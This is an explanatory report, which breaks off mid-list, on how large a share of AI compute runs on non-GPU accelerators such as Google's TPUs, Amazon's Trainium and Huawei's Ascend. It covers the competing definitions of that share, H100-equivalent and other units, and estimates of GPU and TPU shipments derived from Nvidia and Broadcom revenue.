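# The share of AI compute that runs on chips other than GPUs

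## What counts as a non-GPU accelerator

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built or sold mainly to train and run AI models. Graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, provide most of the world's AI computing power. The rest comes from chips of other designs, including Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium, Huawei's Ascend and several smaller families. Estimates of what computing power costs, or of how much a company or country has, depend on how large the non-GPU share is. That share is hard to determine because few of the makers publish sales and because "the share" can mean any of three different shares.

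### What an accelerator does

Nearly all the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication. A neural network consists largely of weights, which are numbers arranged in tables called matrices. To process text, the chip multiplies the numbers that represent the text by the weights of one layer, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. This takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, for every token (a word or part of one). Amazon's open model Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for any one token, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). Each token therefore takes roughly 110 billion operations. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another's results, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do thousands of them at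 once.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer repeatedly runs a very large amount of data through the model, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Inference runs the finished model to answer a user. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference.

Inference has two stages, as Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt, and its speed is limited by arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read weights from memory again for each token. A rough calculation shows that memory limits decode far more than arithmetic does. Amazon's Trainium3 can do 2,517 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 4.9 terabytes of memory a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).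 In theory, that is enough arithmetic for about 23,000 Ergo tokens a second. But at one byte per weight, each token for a single user requires reading 55 gigabytes, which the memory can do only about 90 times a second. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users from one reading of the weights and by spreading a model over many chips. Some designers now build chips only for decode.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are called GPUs because they descend from graphics chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Drawing a picture means doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels. A GPU does this with thousands of small cores, which programmers can use for almost any parallel task, from physics simulation to neural networks.

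A chip designed only for AI lacks most of that freedom. The central part of a TPU is a matrix unit built as a grid of simple cells, called a systolic array, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* outlines. In the classic arrangement, each cell holds a weight, and the inputs enter at one edge and move across the grid. Each cell multiplies its weight by the input, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum to its neighbour. The chip can therefore read a number from memory once and use it many times, without writing every intermediate result back. Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, has grids of 256 by 256, or 65,536 cells each.

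The line between GPUs and other AI accelerators is blurry. Since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had their own matrix units, called tensor cores, which do most of the AI arithmetic. Specialised chips also have no great lead in raw speed. Tom's Hardware puts Google's Ironwood at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a Blackwell GPU at about 5,000. GPUs differ from other accelerators in their descent from graphics chips and the general programmability that came with it.

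### The chip families

Nearly every company that designs accelerators hires TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to manufacture them. Many also hire a second firm to turn their architecture into a layout that TSMC can produce. These partners' financial reports sometimes reveal information that the designer doesn't disclose.

**TPU.** Google designs the high-level architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom, an American chip company, handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, so Google in effect buys its TPUs from Broadcom, according to Epoch AI. MediaTek, a Taiwanese firm, has since taken on part of the work. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026), MediaTek is reportedly leading work on one eighth-generation chip, the TPU 8i, and Broadcom is co-designing the other, the TPU 8t. Sources differ on when MediaTek joined. Tom's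 Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* dates its arrival to the eighth generation, but the same outlet's May survey says it also worked on Ironwood, an earlier chip.

Google is the main user of TPUs, for its Gemini models and for products such as Search. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a large outside user and in October 2025 committed to up to a million TPUs. In November 2026, Ironwood was still the newest generally available TPU. Google had announced the 8t for training and the 8i for inference in April, and the 8tx and the 8i Max on 9 November, but Google Cloud listed all four as "coming soon".

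**Trainium and Inferentia.** Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, develops Amazon's accelerators with the outside firms Marvell and Alchip. Trainium now handles both training and inference, despite its name, and Inferentia is probably a small part of the total. Anthropic is the largest customer, and OpenAI has contracted for two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. On 1 December 2026, Amazon put a companion system called Trainium3SR into limited preview. It runs prefill on Trainium3 and decode on a second chip, which keeps its data in SRAM, a fast memory on the chip itself. Dotson reports that Ergo runs at 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and at up to 2,200 on the two chips together. No customer has Trainium4 yet. According to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese outlet's report from Amazon's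 annual cloud conference, it should follow in the second half of 2027 and is specified to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth. Amazon's targets a year earlier were six times and four times.

**MTIA and Maia.** Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) runs inference for Facebook and Instagram, and Meta is one of Broadcom's custom-chip customers. In March 2026, Meta announced four more generations, the MTIA 300 to 500, for deployment through 2027. Meta says they do not replace Nvidia's GPUs, on which it trains its largest models. Microsoft, with Marvell as a partner, deployed its Maia 200 in January 2026. By May, the chip was serving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and Microsoft's own Copilot. Tom's Hardware reports that the previous chip, the Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale, so a launch announcement alone is weak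 evidence that a chip family is in wide use.

**Ascend and Siyuan.** Huawei's Ascend 910 series is the leading line of Chinese-designed accelerators. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and a separate manufacturing chain now produces the chips, with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC making the 910C. Outsiders can't easily tell who uses them. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform as of May 2026 and found only one notable lab, Zhipu AI, that disclosed training on Ascend. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has reportedly trained on Ascend too, but its model documentation does not mention it. Cambricon, a Beijing company, sells a competing line called Siyuan.

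**Gaudi, Cerebras and Groq.** Intel offers its Gaudi chips to any buyer but has had little success so far. It cut its shipment goals by more than 30% in 2024, and immature software has hampered the Gaudi 3. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other firms would cut into dozens of chips. Groq designed a chip for fast inference that holds weights in on-chip SRAM, an approach similar to Trainium3SR's. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder.

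### Three different shares

Tom's Hardware's May survey gives Nvidia about 70% of the AI chip market and includes a projection that servers based on ASICs will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for one kind of job, and the industry uses the term for chips such as TPUs and Trainium. The first figure is a share of a chip market and the second is a share of servers, so they aren't parts of the same total, even though they add up to nearly 100%. For example, GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, are included in the roughly 30% of the chip market that Nvidia doesn't hold, but not in the 27.8%.

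Three shares are in circulation:

- The **non-GPU share** covers every accelerator that is not a GPU, whoever designs it and whoever buys it.
- The **custom share** covers accelerators that a company designs, often with a partner, mainly for its own data centres. Their opposite is the merchant chip, designed for sale to any buyer.
- The **non-Nvidia share** covers everything that some other company supplies.

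A TPU in a Google data centre belongs to all three, which is probably why people mix them up. The families come apart elsewhere.

| Chip | Non-GPU | Custom | Non-Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, Blackwell | no | no | no |
| AMD Instinct | no | no | yes |
| Google TPU | yes | yes, but now also sold to others | yes |
| Amazon Trainium | yes | yes, with outside sales planned | yes |
| Meta MTIA, Microsoft Maia | yes | yes | yes |
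| Huawei Ascend | yes | partly | yes |
| Cambricon Siyuan, Intel Gaudi, Cerebras | yes | no | yes |
| An Nvidia chip of Groq's design | yes | no | no |

AMD's Instinct chips are GPUs that it sells to anyone, so a buyer who moves from Nvidia to AMD raises the non-Nvidia share of compute but not the non-GPU share. Huawei's Ascend is a non-GPU chip, but Huawei both sells it and uses it, for instance in its own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists among the sites studied. An analyst adding up "custom silicon" could therefore reasonably include Ascend or leave it out.

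A chip can move from the custom category to the merchant category without any change to its design, as the TPU shows. For most of the TPU's history, Google kept the chips in its own buildings and outsiders could only rent them. Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres, and that TPUs have nearly 100 customers. An Ironwood TPU in a customer's building is effectively a merchant chip. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the company's third-quarter call in 2026 that it intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud in late 2027, as 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. If both firms eventually sell most of their output, the custom share could collapse even though the same chips are doing the same work.

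An Nvidia chip built on Groq's design would raise the non-GPU share and lower the non-Nvidia share, whereas AMD's GPUs do the opposite. "Nvidia" and "GPU" have been near-synonyms for a decade, and many estimates implicitly depend on that.

The non-GPU share is the most stable of the three measures because it depends on the type of chip rather than on its maker's current sales policy. In the rest of this report, it means the computing power of all non-GPU accelerators divided by that of all accelerators. The non-Nvidia share is more useful for studying Nvidia's market power, and the custom share is more useful for studying prices, since a company that designs its own chip avoids paying a merchant chipmaker's full margin.

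### Stock or shipments, owned or used, and in which unit

Even with a fixed definition, the percentage depends on whether analysts count chips or computing power. Epoch AI's overview estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had supplied about half of the roughly 20 million accelerators shipped by the five largest designers, but over 66% of the computing power. The non-Nvidia share was about half by number of chips but under 34% by computing power, because the average Nvidia chip is more powerful than the average rival chip. Computing power is the better measure of how much AI work the chips can do. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), a chip's peak 8-bit speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100.

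The share depends just as much on the period it covers. The stock is everything delivered up to a given date, while shipments are the deliveries of one period, usually a quarter. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of some 26% a quarter, and if it were steady, the newest quarter would make up about a fifth of everything ever delivered. If, for example, non-GPU chips were 20% of all earlier deliveries and 40% of the newest quarter's, they would make up 40% of shipments but only 24% of the stock. A headline about a surge in TPUs can therefore be right even when the stock figure has barely moved. This report uses the stock by default, including chips that have not yet been installed, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public database, aims to count chips once the maker has delivered them.

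A company's non-GPU share also depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers, the firms behind the most capable models, do not own the chips they train and run their models on. Amazon owns the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses, so those chips raise the non-GPU share of both the compute Amazon owns and the compute Anthropic uses. Adding the two would count the chips twice. The fact that a cloud company designs its own chips is also weak evidence of which chips its customers use. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud division said at the event where he promoted Trainium4 that the division plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years.

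The share also depends on which chip designers are counted. Epoch AI's methodology lists six: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. These include both of the big GPU makers and account for the great majority of the world's computing power. The list leaves out the non-GPU chips MTIA, Maia, Gaudi and Cerebras, so a share calculated from it is probably somewhat too low.

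## How unlike chips are added into one total

A non-GPU share is one total divided by another, so every chip in both totals must be counted in the same unit. This is difficult because a GB200, a TPU and a Siyuan differ in arithmetic speed, memory and power draw, and the ratio between any two of them depends on which measure is used. Most public estimates use arithmetic speed, expressed in H100-equivalents.

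### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI calculates a fleet's total as follows:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | about 5,000 | about 2.5 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 4,614 | about 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | about 0.66 |
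| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | about 515 | about 0.26 |

It takes nearly four Siyuan 590s to match one H100 on this measure, and nearly ten to match one GB200. The GB200 is a board with two Blackwell GPUs and one CPU, but the figure in the table is for one of its GPUs. Nvidia also sells the GPU on its own as the B200, which is slightly slower. Epoch AI puts the difference at 10% and uses the higher figure by default, since most Blackwell GPUs appear to go into 72-GPU racks that use GB200 boards.

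Suppose a company owns one million TPU v7 and one million GB200. The TPUs come to 2.33 million H100e and the GPUs to 2.53 million, so the TPU share is 48%. That share depends on the choice to count dense 8-bit operations, but not on the use of the H100 as the unit, because any reference chip would cancel out of the division. Epoch AI picked the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 and is easier to picture than a count of operations.

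The number of bits is the amount of storage each number takes up. An 8-bit number can have 256 values, and a 16-bit number can have 65,536. Neural networks work surprisingly well with less precise numbers, and a chip can multiply more of them per second, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because it understood them to be widely used now for inference, and for training at the major labs.

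The total counts 8-bit operations in either FP8 (floating-point) or INT8 (integer) format, so it can include chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910 series, whose only 8-bit format is INT8. This slightly favors those chips, because integers are evenly spaced and so suit inference better than training, where the numbers range over many orders of magnitude.

"Dense" figures exclude the doubled speeds that Nvidia's data sheets often print. Nvidia's recent GPUs can skip half the multiplications if two of every four weights are zero, but few large models have their zeros arranged that way. An analyst who used the doubled figure for the GB200 (about 10,000) and the dense one for the TPU would get a TPU share of 32% instead of 48%.

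### The same fleet in other units

Epoch AI argues that operations per second is the most useful single measure because AI chips are made to perform operations. Other units are defensible, and some give a different result for the same two million chips. The figures below come from the makers' published specifications, except for the power figures, which are rough estimates for whole systems.

| Unit | One TPU v7 | One GB200 | TPU share of the fleet |
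|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Dense 8-bit operations (H100e) | 4,614 trillion/s | 5,000 trillion/s | 48% |
| Dense 16-bit operations | 2,307 trillion/s | 2,500 trillion/s | 48% |
| Total processing performance | 36,900 | 40,000 | 48% |
| Operations in the fastest format | 4,614 trillion/s (8-bit) | 10,000 trillion/s (4-bit) | 32% |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 48% |
| Power | about 1.1 kW | about 1.7 kW | about 39% |

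**Chip counts**, the figure companies are most likely to disclose, give every chip the same weight. This causes little distortion here because the two chips are close in speed. But in a fleet of one million Siyuan 590s and one million GB200s, the Siyuans would be 50% of the chips and only 9% of the total in H100e.

Companies differ in what they count as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Epoch AI interprets this as three million packages, because Huang was counting the two pieces of silicon, or dies, inside each one. Google's Ironwood TPU also has two compute dies per package. Counting GPUs by die, as Huang did, and TPUs by package, as Google does, would give a TPU share of 33%.

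**16-bit operations** were the usual unit before 8-bit formats spread, and they still suit training runs that use 16-bit numbers. For most chips the choice of unit makes little difference to the comparison, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. *Chip Specifications*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. Trainium3 is an exception, with 2,517 trillion 8-bit operations a second but only about 671 trillion 16-bit ones. It counts as 1.27 H100s in 8-bit operations and 0.68 in 16-bit operations, so a fleet with many Trainium3 chips would look much smaller if measured in 16-bit operations.

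**Total processing performance** is the measure used in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and takes the highest result across the formats that the chip supports. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Multiplying by the bits cancels the usual speed gain from narrower numbers. A GB200, for example, scores 40,000 at either 8 or 4 bits because its 4-bit speed is exactly twice its 8-bit speed.

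The cancellation fails when a designer speeds up one format more than the others, as Nvidia did with the GB300, the successor to the GB200. The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed, about 5,000 trillion operations per second, but its 4-bit speed is three times that, about 15,000 trillion. Its score is therefore 60,000. If GB300s replaced the GB200s in the example fleet, the TPU share would fall from 48% to 38%, but the H100e share would not change.

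Rating each chip by its **fastest available format** changes the result most, because support for 4-bit arithmetic varies widely. Blackwell GPUs support it, but the H100 and H200 don't. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second for a standalone B200. Among non-GPU chips, TPU v7 and Trainium2 lack 4-bit arithmetic, and Trainium3 accepts 4-bit numbers but multiplies them no faster than 8-bit ones. Google has added 4-bit arithmetic to its eighth TPU generation, so the gap between TPUs and Blackwell should narrow as those chips arrive.

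Counting each chip at its fastest cuts the TPU share of the fleet to 32%, or to 24% if the GPUs are GB300s. This method counts a 4-bit multiplication the same as an 8-bit one, which is valid only for a model that can run on 4-bit numbers, with just 16 possible values, without losing quality. If the company's GB200s spent half their time on 4-bit work and half on 8-bit work, their average peak would be 7,500 trillion operations per second and the TPU share would be 38%.

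Chips without 4-bit arithmetic can also get part of the benefit of 4-bit formats. They can store a model's weights in 4 bits and expand them just before multiplying, which saves memory and memory traffic but no arithmetic. Those savings are most of the benefit in decode, where memory is usually the limit. The 32% is therefore better read as a lower bound than as an alternative estimate.

**Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. The case for using it is that decode tends to depend more on bandwidth than on arithmetic, as SemiAnalysis found when it benchmarked Nvidia's GPUs against AMD's. TPU v7 and GB200 are about as close in bandwidth as in arithmetic, so the share stays at 48%. The choice of unit matters much more for some other chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with arithmetic slow enough to meet the export rules of the time. It is worth about 0.15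 H100s in 8-bit operations but about 1.2 in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI cites an analysts' estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, which would be a minor addition to China's computing power if measured in 8-bit operations but a large one if measured in bandwidth.

**Power** is easier for outsiders to observe than chip counts, but it gives extra weight to inefficient chips because it measures the electricity they use rather than the computation they perform. One million H100s are rated at 700 megawatts and one million GB200s at 1,200 megawatts. Of their combined total, the H100s make up 37% of the power but 28% of the H100e.

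Epoch AI's power totals use each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most electricity it can draw continuously. A whole data centre draws about twice the sum of those ratings. Google hasn't published a rating for Ironwood, but says a full pod of 9,216 chips comes to nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200s draws around 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU. Those figures may not cover the same equipment, so the 39% in the table is approximate.

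Spending is another possible unit, but it mixes computing power with the seller's profit margin.

For these two chips, most of the choices barely change the share, and the uncertainty about how many chips exist matters more. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip quantities extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the company had 1.5 million TPUs instead of one million, the TPU share in H100e would be 58%, and if it had about 670,000, the share would be 38%. Only the 4-bit figure is outside that range.

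### What peak arithmetic leaves out

Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that real workloads almost never reach a chip's peak performance. Because the shortfall varies from chip to chip, shares based on peak figures differ from shares based on achieved performance.

The problem is especially severe in agentic work, where a model takes many steps on its own, calls tools, and keeps a long and growing record of what it has done. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of agentic coding with contexts of up to a million tokens, reports that such work now dominates inference traffic. At each step, nearly all of the prompt is text that the model has already processed. A chip can reuse the intermediate results if they are still in its memory, in the KV cache, as they are for more than 95% of lookups in the benchmark's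 sessions. If the chip has run out of room, it has to calculate them again.

Free memory therefore limits how many sessions a chip can serve at once, and chips can differ much more in free memory than in arithmetic speed. As a rough example, a model with 1.1 trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,100 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which leaves 180 for users' caches, or about 11 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s, with 288 gigabytes each, has about 273 per chip left after loading the same model. Each GB300 has about 24 times as much free memory as each H100, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed.

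The operator could spread the weights across more H100s. With 32, each has about 46 gigabytes free, and the GB300's lead falls to a factor of six. But the chips then have to exchange intermediate results over slower links. According to SemiAnalysis' specifications, an H100 exchanges data at 450 gigabytes a second with the other seven GPUs in its group, but at 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second with anything outside it. Memory size and communication speed therefore both limit inference, and an H100e total reflects neither.

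### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which combines operations per second with memory and inter-chip communication (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index models how much of a fixed workload each kind of chip can serve and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

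An operator can raise a chip's total output across all users by having it serve more requests at once, but each user then receives tokens more slowly.

In a test with 1,536 simultaneous requests, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens a second in total, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 in total, or 161 for each user. The same type of hardware had about sixty times the measured capacity in the first case, so a capacity figure means little without a fixed workload and speed.

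On the agentic workloads in the index, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, but it counts as 2.5 H100e. Capacity also depends heavily on how the chips are linked. GB300s in racks of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300s in servers of eight, even though both use the same generation of silicon.

These are modelled numbers, but measurements point the same way. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports an agentic coding test in which each GB300 supported 57.5 simultaneous agents and each H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41 per chip and about 24 per megawatt. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory, so the per-chip ratio might have been expected to fall below 25. A different model and different speed requirements could easily explain the discrepancy, which suggests that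 25 is not a constant of the hardware.

Equipment outside the accelerator also affects how much a server produces. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius on a single server with eight B300s. Adding a shared store for the KV cache, on ordinary solid-state drives, raised output per GPU-hour by a factor of 3.7 without changing the server's H100e.

Epoch AI also combined the index with its data on chip sales to measure growth. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the average H100e could do about 77% more agentic inference at the end of the year than at the start, so H100e counts from 2023 and 2026 are not equivalent for this purpose. Much of the increase is probably due to a change in the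 mix, as chips with large memories and fast links became a bigger part of the total.

### What this implies for a share in H100e

A share measured in H100e is a share of peak arithmetic. It is a reasonable guide for training and prefill, which depend mainly on arithmetic. For agentic inference, it could be much too high or much too low, depending on how the non-GPU chips compare with new and old GPUs.

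If the example fleet also included one million H100s, an older generation, the TPU share in H100e would be 40%. Weighting the chips by agentic inference instead would count an H100 as 1 and a GB200 as 25 (the figure for a GB300, used for simplicity). If a TPU v7 did as much inference per operation as a Blackwell GPU, it would count as about 23, and the TPU share would rise to 47% because the H100s would make up almost none of the total. If it did only as much per operation as an H100, it would count as 2.3, and the TPU share would drop to 8%.

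TPU v7 is much closer to Blackwell in its specifications. It has 192 gigabytes of memory, about the same as a GB200, and nearly the same memory bandwidth. Its links to other chips are slower, at 1.2 terabytes a second against 1.8, counting both directions. They form a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join, so each chip connects directly only to its neighbours, whereas a switch connects any two GPUs in Nvidia's rack. But a TPU pod has thousands of chips, compared with 72 in the rack.

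The available measurements mostly compare costs, so they are indirect evidence of capacity per chip. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) presented the first third-party inference results for Ironwood and found up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. The test favoured the TPU in some respects. All the chips ran the model in 8-bit numbers, which left Blackwell's 4-bit units idle, and Google had chosen that model as the first to optimise for its new software. The test also used single-turn requests. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici noted two months later in *The Iron(wood) Throne* (2026) that many TPU customers wanted agentic results instead.

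By late November, there were also comparisons with Nvidia's GB300. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 and TPUs now match or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trainium3 narrowly led on agentic work with a 4-bit model, although the Nvidia system began its answers sooner.

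These results make the 8% case hard to believe. If a TPU did a tenth as much inference per operation as a GB300, it would have to cost about a tenth as much per operation to match the GB300's cost per token, and the real price gap is much smaller. For the newest chips, a share in H100e is therefore probably a tolerable approximation even for agentic inference, though one that somewhat overstates the non-GPU share, because non-GPU chips did well in these tests partly through lower cost rather than higher output per chip.

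Google's Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, is worth about 0.93 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic but has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100 and 96 for Trainium2. If chips were valued by their usefulness for agentic work, many older non-GPU chips would presumably count for less, as would H100s. The effect on the non-GPU share of the whole stock therefore depends on whether GPUs or other chips make up more of the old hardware still in it.

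## How GPU and TPU shipments are inferred from company revenue

Analysts work out how many GPUs and TPUs have shipped from revenue, which listed companies report every quarter. For one chip model, the calculation is:

chips shipped = revenue from the chip line × the model's share of that revenue ÷ the model's average price

If a company earned $10 billion from accelerators, and 60% of that came from one model that sold for $30,000, it shipped 200,000 chips of that model. For Nvidia, analysts take the revenue directly from the company's accounts, and a few disclosed totals can serve as a check. For Google's TPUs, analysts also have to infer the revenue, using a supplier's accounts.

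### Nvidia

Nvidia splits the revenue of its data-centre division into compute and networking. Epoch AI uses only the compute part, since networking revenue comes from cables, switches and similar equipment. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later, and reached $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. A little compute revenue comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI counts 95–99% of the total as hardware.

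Nvidia doesn't consistently break sales down by model, but its executives say a good deal about the mix on earnings calls. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, they put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion. Dividing that by about $37,000, the midpoint of Epoch AI's price range for a GB200, gives roughly 300,000 Blackwell GPUs. About two-thirds of that quarter fell in 2024, so Epoch AI's table lists about 200,000 for the last calendar quarter of 2024. This conversion assumes that sales are steady within each fiscal quarter, which is slightly wrong when they are growing fast.

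The mix of chips sold matters because their prices differ so much. Nvidia's H20, the slowed-down chip for China, sold for around $12,000, less than half the price of an H100. The same revenue therefore represents more than twice as many chips if it comes from H20s rather than H100s, but far less total computing power.

Prices are harder to establish than revenue. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some reports price the bare GPU and others a share of a server. In one cost breakdown, an eight-GPU server costs 38% more than its eight GPUs. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but when firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble them, much of that extra money doesn't go to Nvidia. Blackwell prices are further complicated because most of these GPUs go into racks of 72. Epoch AI collected rack prices of $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per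 GPU, but part of that is networking revenue and part goes to other suppliers. Epoch AI settled on $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales through October of that year, excluding China. They can be set against the model's output:

| | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
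| Hopper GPUs (H100, H200) | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 7.0 million | 6.8 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The last row counts each Blackwell GPU as 2.53 H100e. The two errors nearly cancel in the chip count but not in computing power, because the missing Blackwells are the faster chips.

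The Hopper result is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its estimate towards Huang's figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher Nvidia prices than intended. Correcting the bug pushed the Hopper estimate above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up almost where it had been. The revenue figures still differ. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, while Epoch AI's reading of the earnings calls gives about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be five million GPUs rather than four million.

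Blackwell is a better test, and there the model falls about 15% short. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the estimated 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs cost about $100 billion. If Nvidia really shipped three million for that money, the average price was about $33,000, the bottom of the range assumed for a GB200, so the assumed prices may be too high. Epoch AI also suggests that buyers took more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than it assumed, or that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

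Huang's figure of six million Blackwells counted dies, according to small print on his slide. Each package has two dies, so the table halves his figure. Revenue confirms this. Six million packages at $33,000 each would have cost $198 billion, but Nvidia's entire compute revenue for the nine months to October 2025, plus the $11 billion of Blackwell sales in the quarter before, was only $122 billion. Counting each die as a package would have raised Nvidia's total for these two generations from 11.6 million H100e to 19 million, and made the non-GPU share of the world's chips look much too small.

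AMD's accounts are less informative because they combine revenue from its Instinct GPUs and EPYC server processors. Epoch AI starts from AMD's statements that Instinct revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024 and $5 billion over the whole year, then estimates the other quarters from product launches and comments on earnings calls. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates Instinct revenue at about $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion. Prices are also uncertain because Microsoft reportedly paid around $10,000 per MI300X, while other buyers may have paid $15,000. AMD is so much smaller than Nvidia that these errors have little effect on the GPU total.

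### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys or what it pays for them. But it buys them through Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips. That revenue was $12.2 billion in Broadcom's fiscal 2024 and almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November 2025.

The $20 billion includes networking chips as well as custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs. Epoch AI separates the two using statements from Broadcom's executives, who have said on earnings calls that XPUs make up 65–70% of AI chip revenue. They gave 65% for one quarter of 2025, and applying that share to the whole year gives about $13 billion in XPU revenue.

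Google's part of the $13 billion is hard to estimate because Broadcom doesn't publish revenue by customer. In 2025, Counterpoint Research could only describe the three existing customers as "believed to be" Google, Meta and ByteDance. However, Meta had to report its 2024 dealings with Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. These came to about $987 million, and subtracting that from Broadcom's XPU revenue leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

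Epoch AI estimates Google's 2025 TPU spending at about $12 billion, using several methods. Analysts have attributed roughly 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue to Google, which is $11.7 billion. Google's capital spending grew by about 75% that year, and if its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12–13 billion. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the analysts presumably start from the same Broadcom accounts, and the calculation from capital spending assumes that Google didn't shift money between TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and buildings. Still, Google was so dominant among Broadcom's customers that the error can't be huge. If Google's share were 80% instead of 90%, the estimated number of TPUs would fall by a ninth.

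### What a TPU costs

A TPU has no market price that outsiders can look up, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the parts. It adds up four items:

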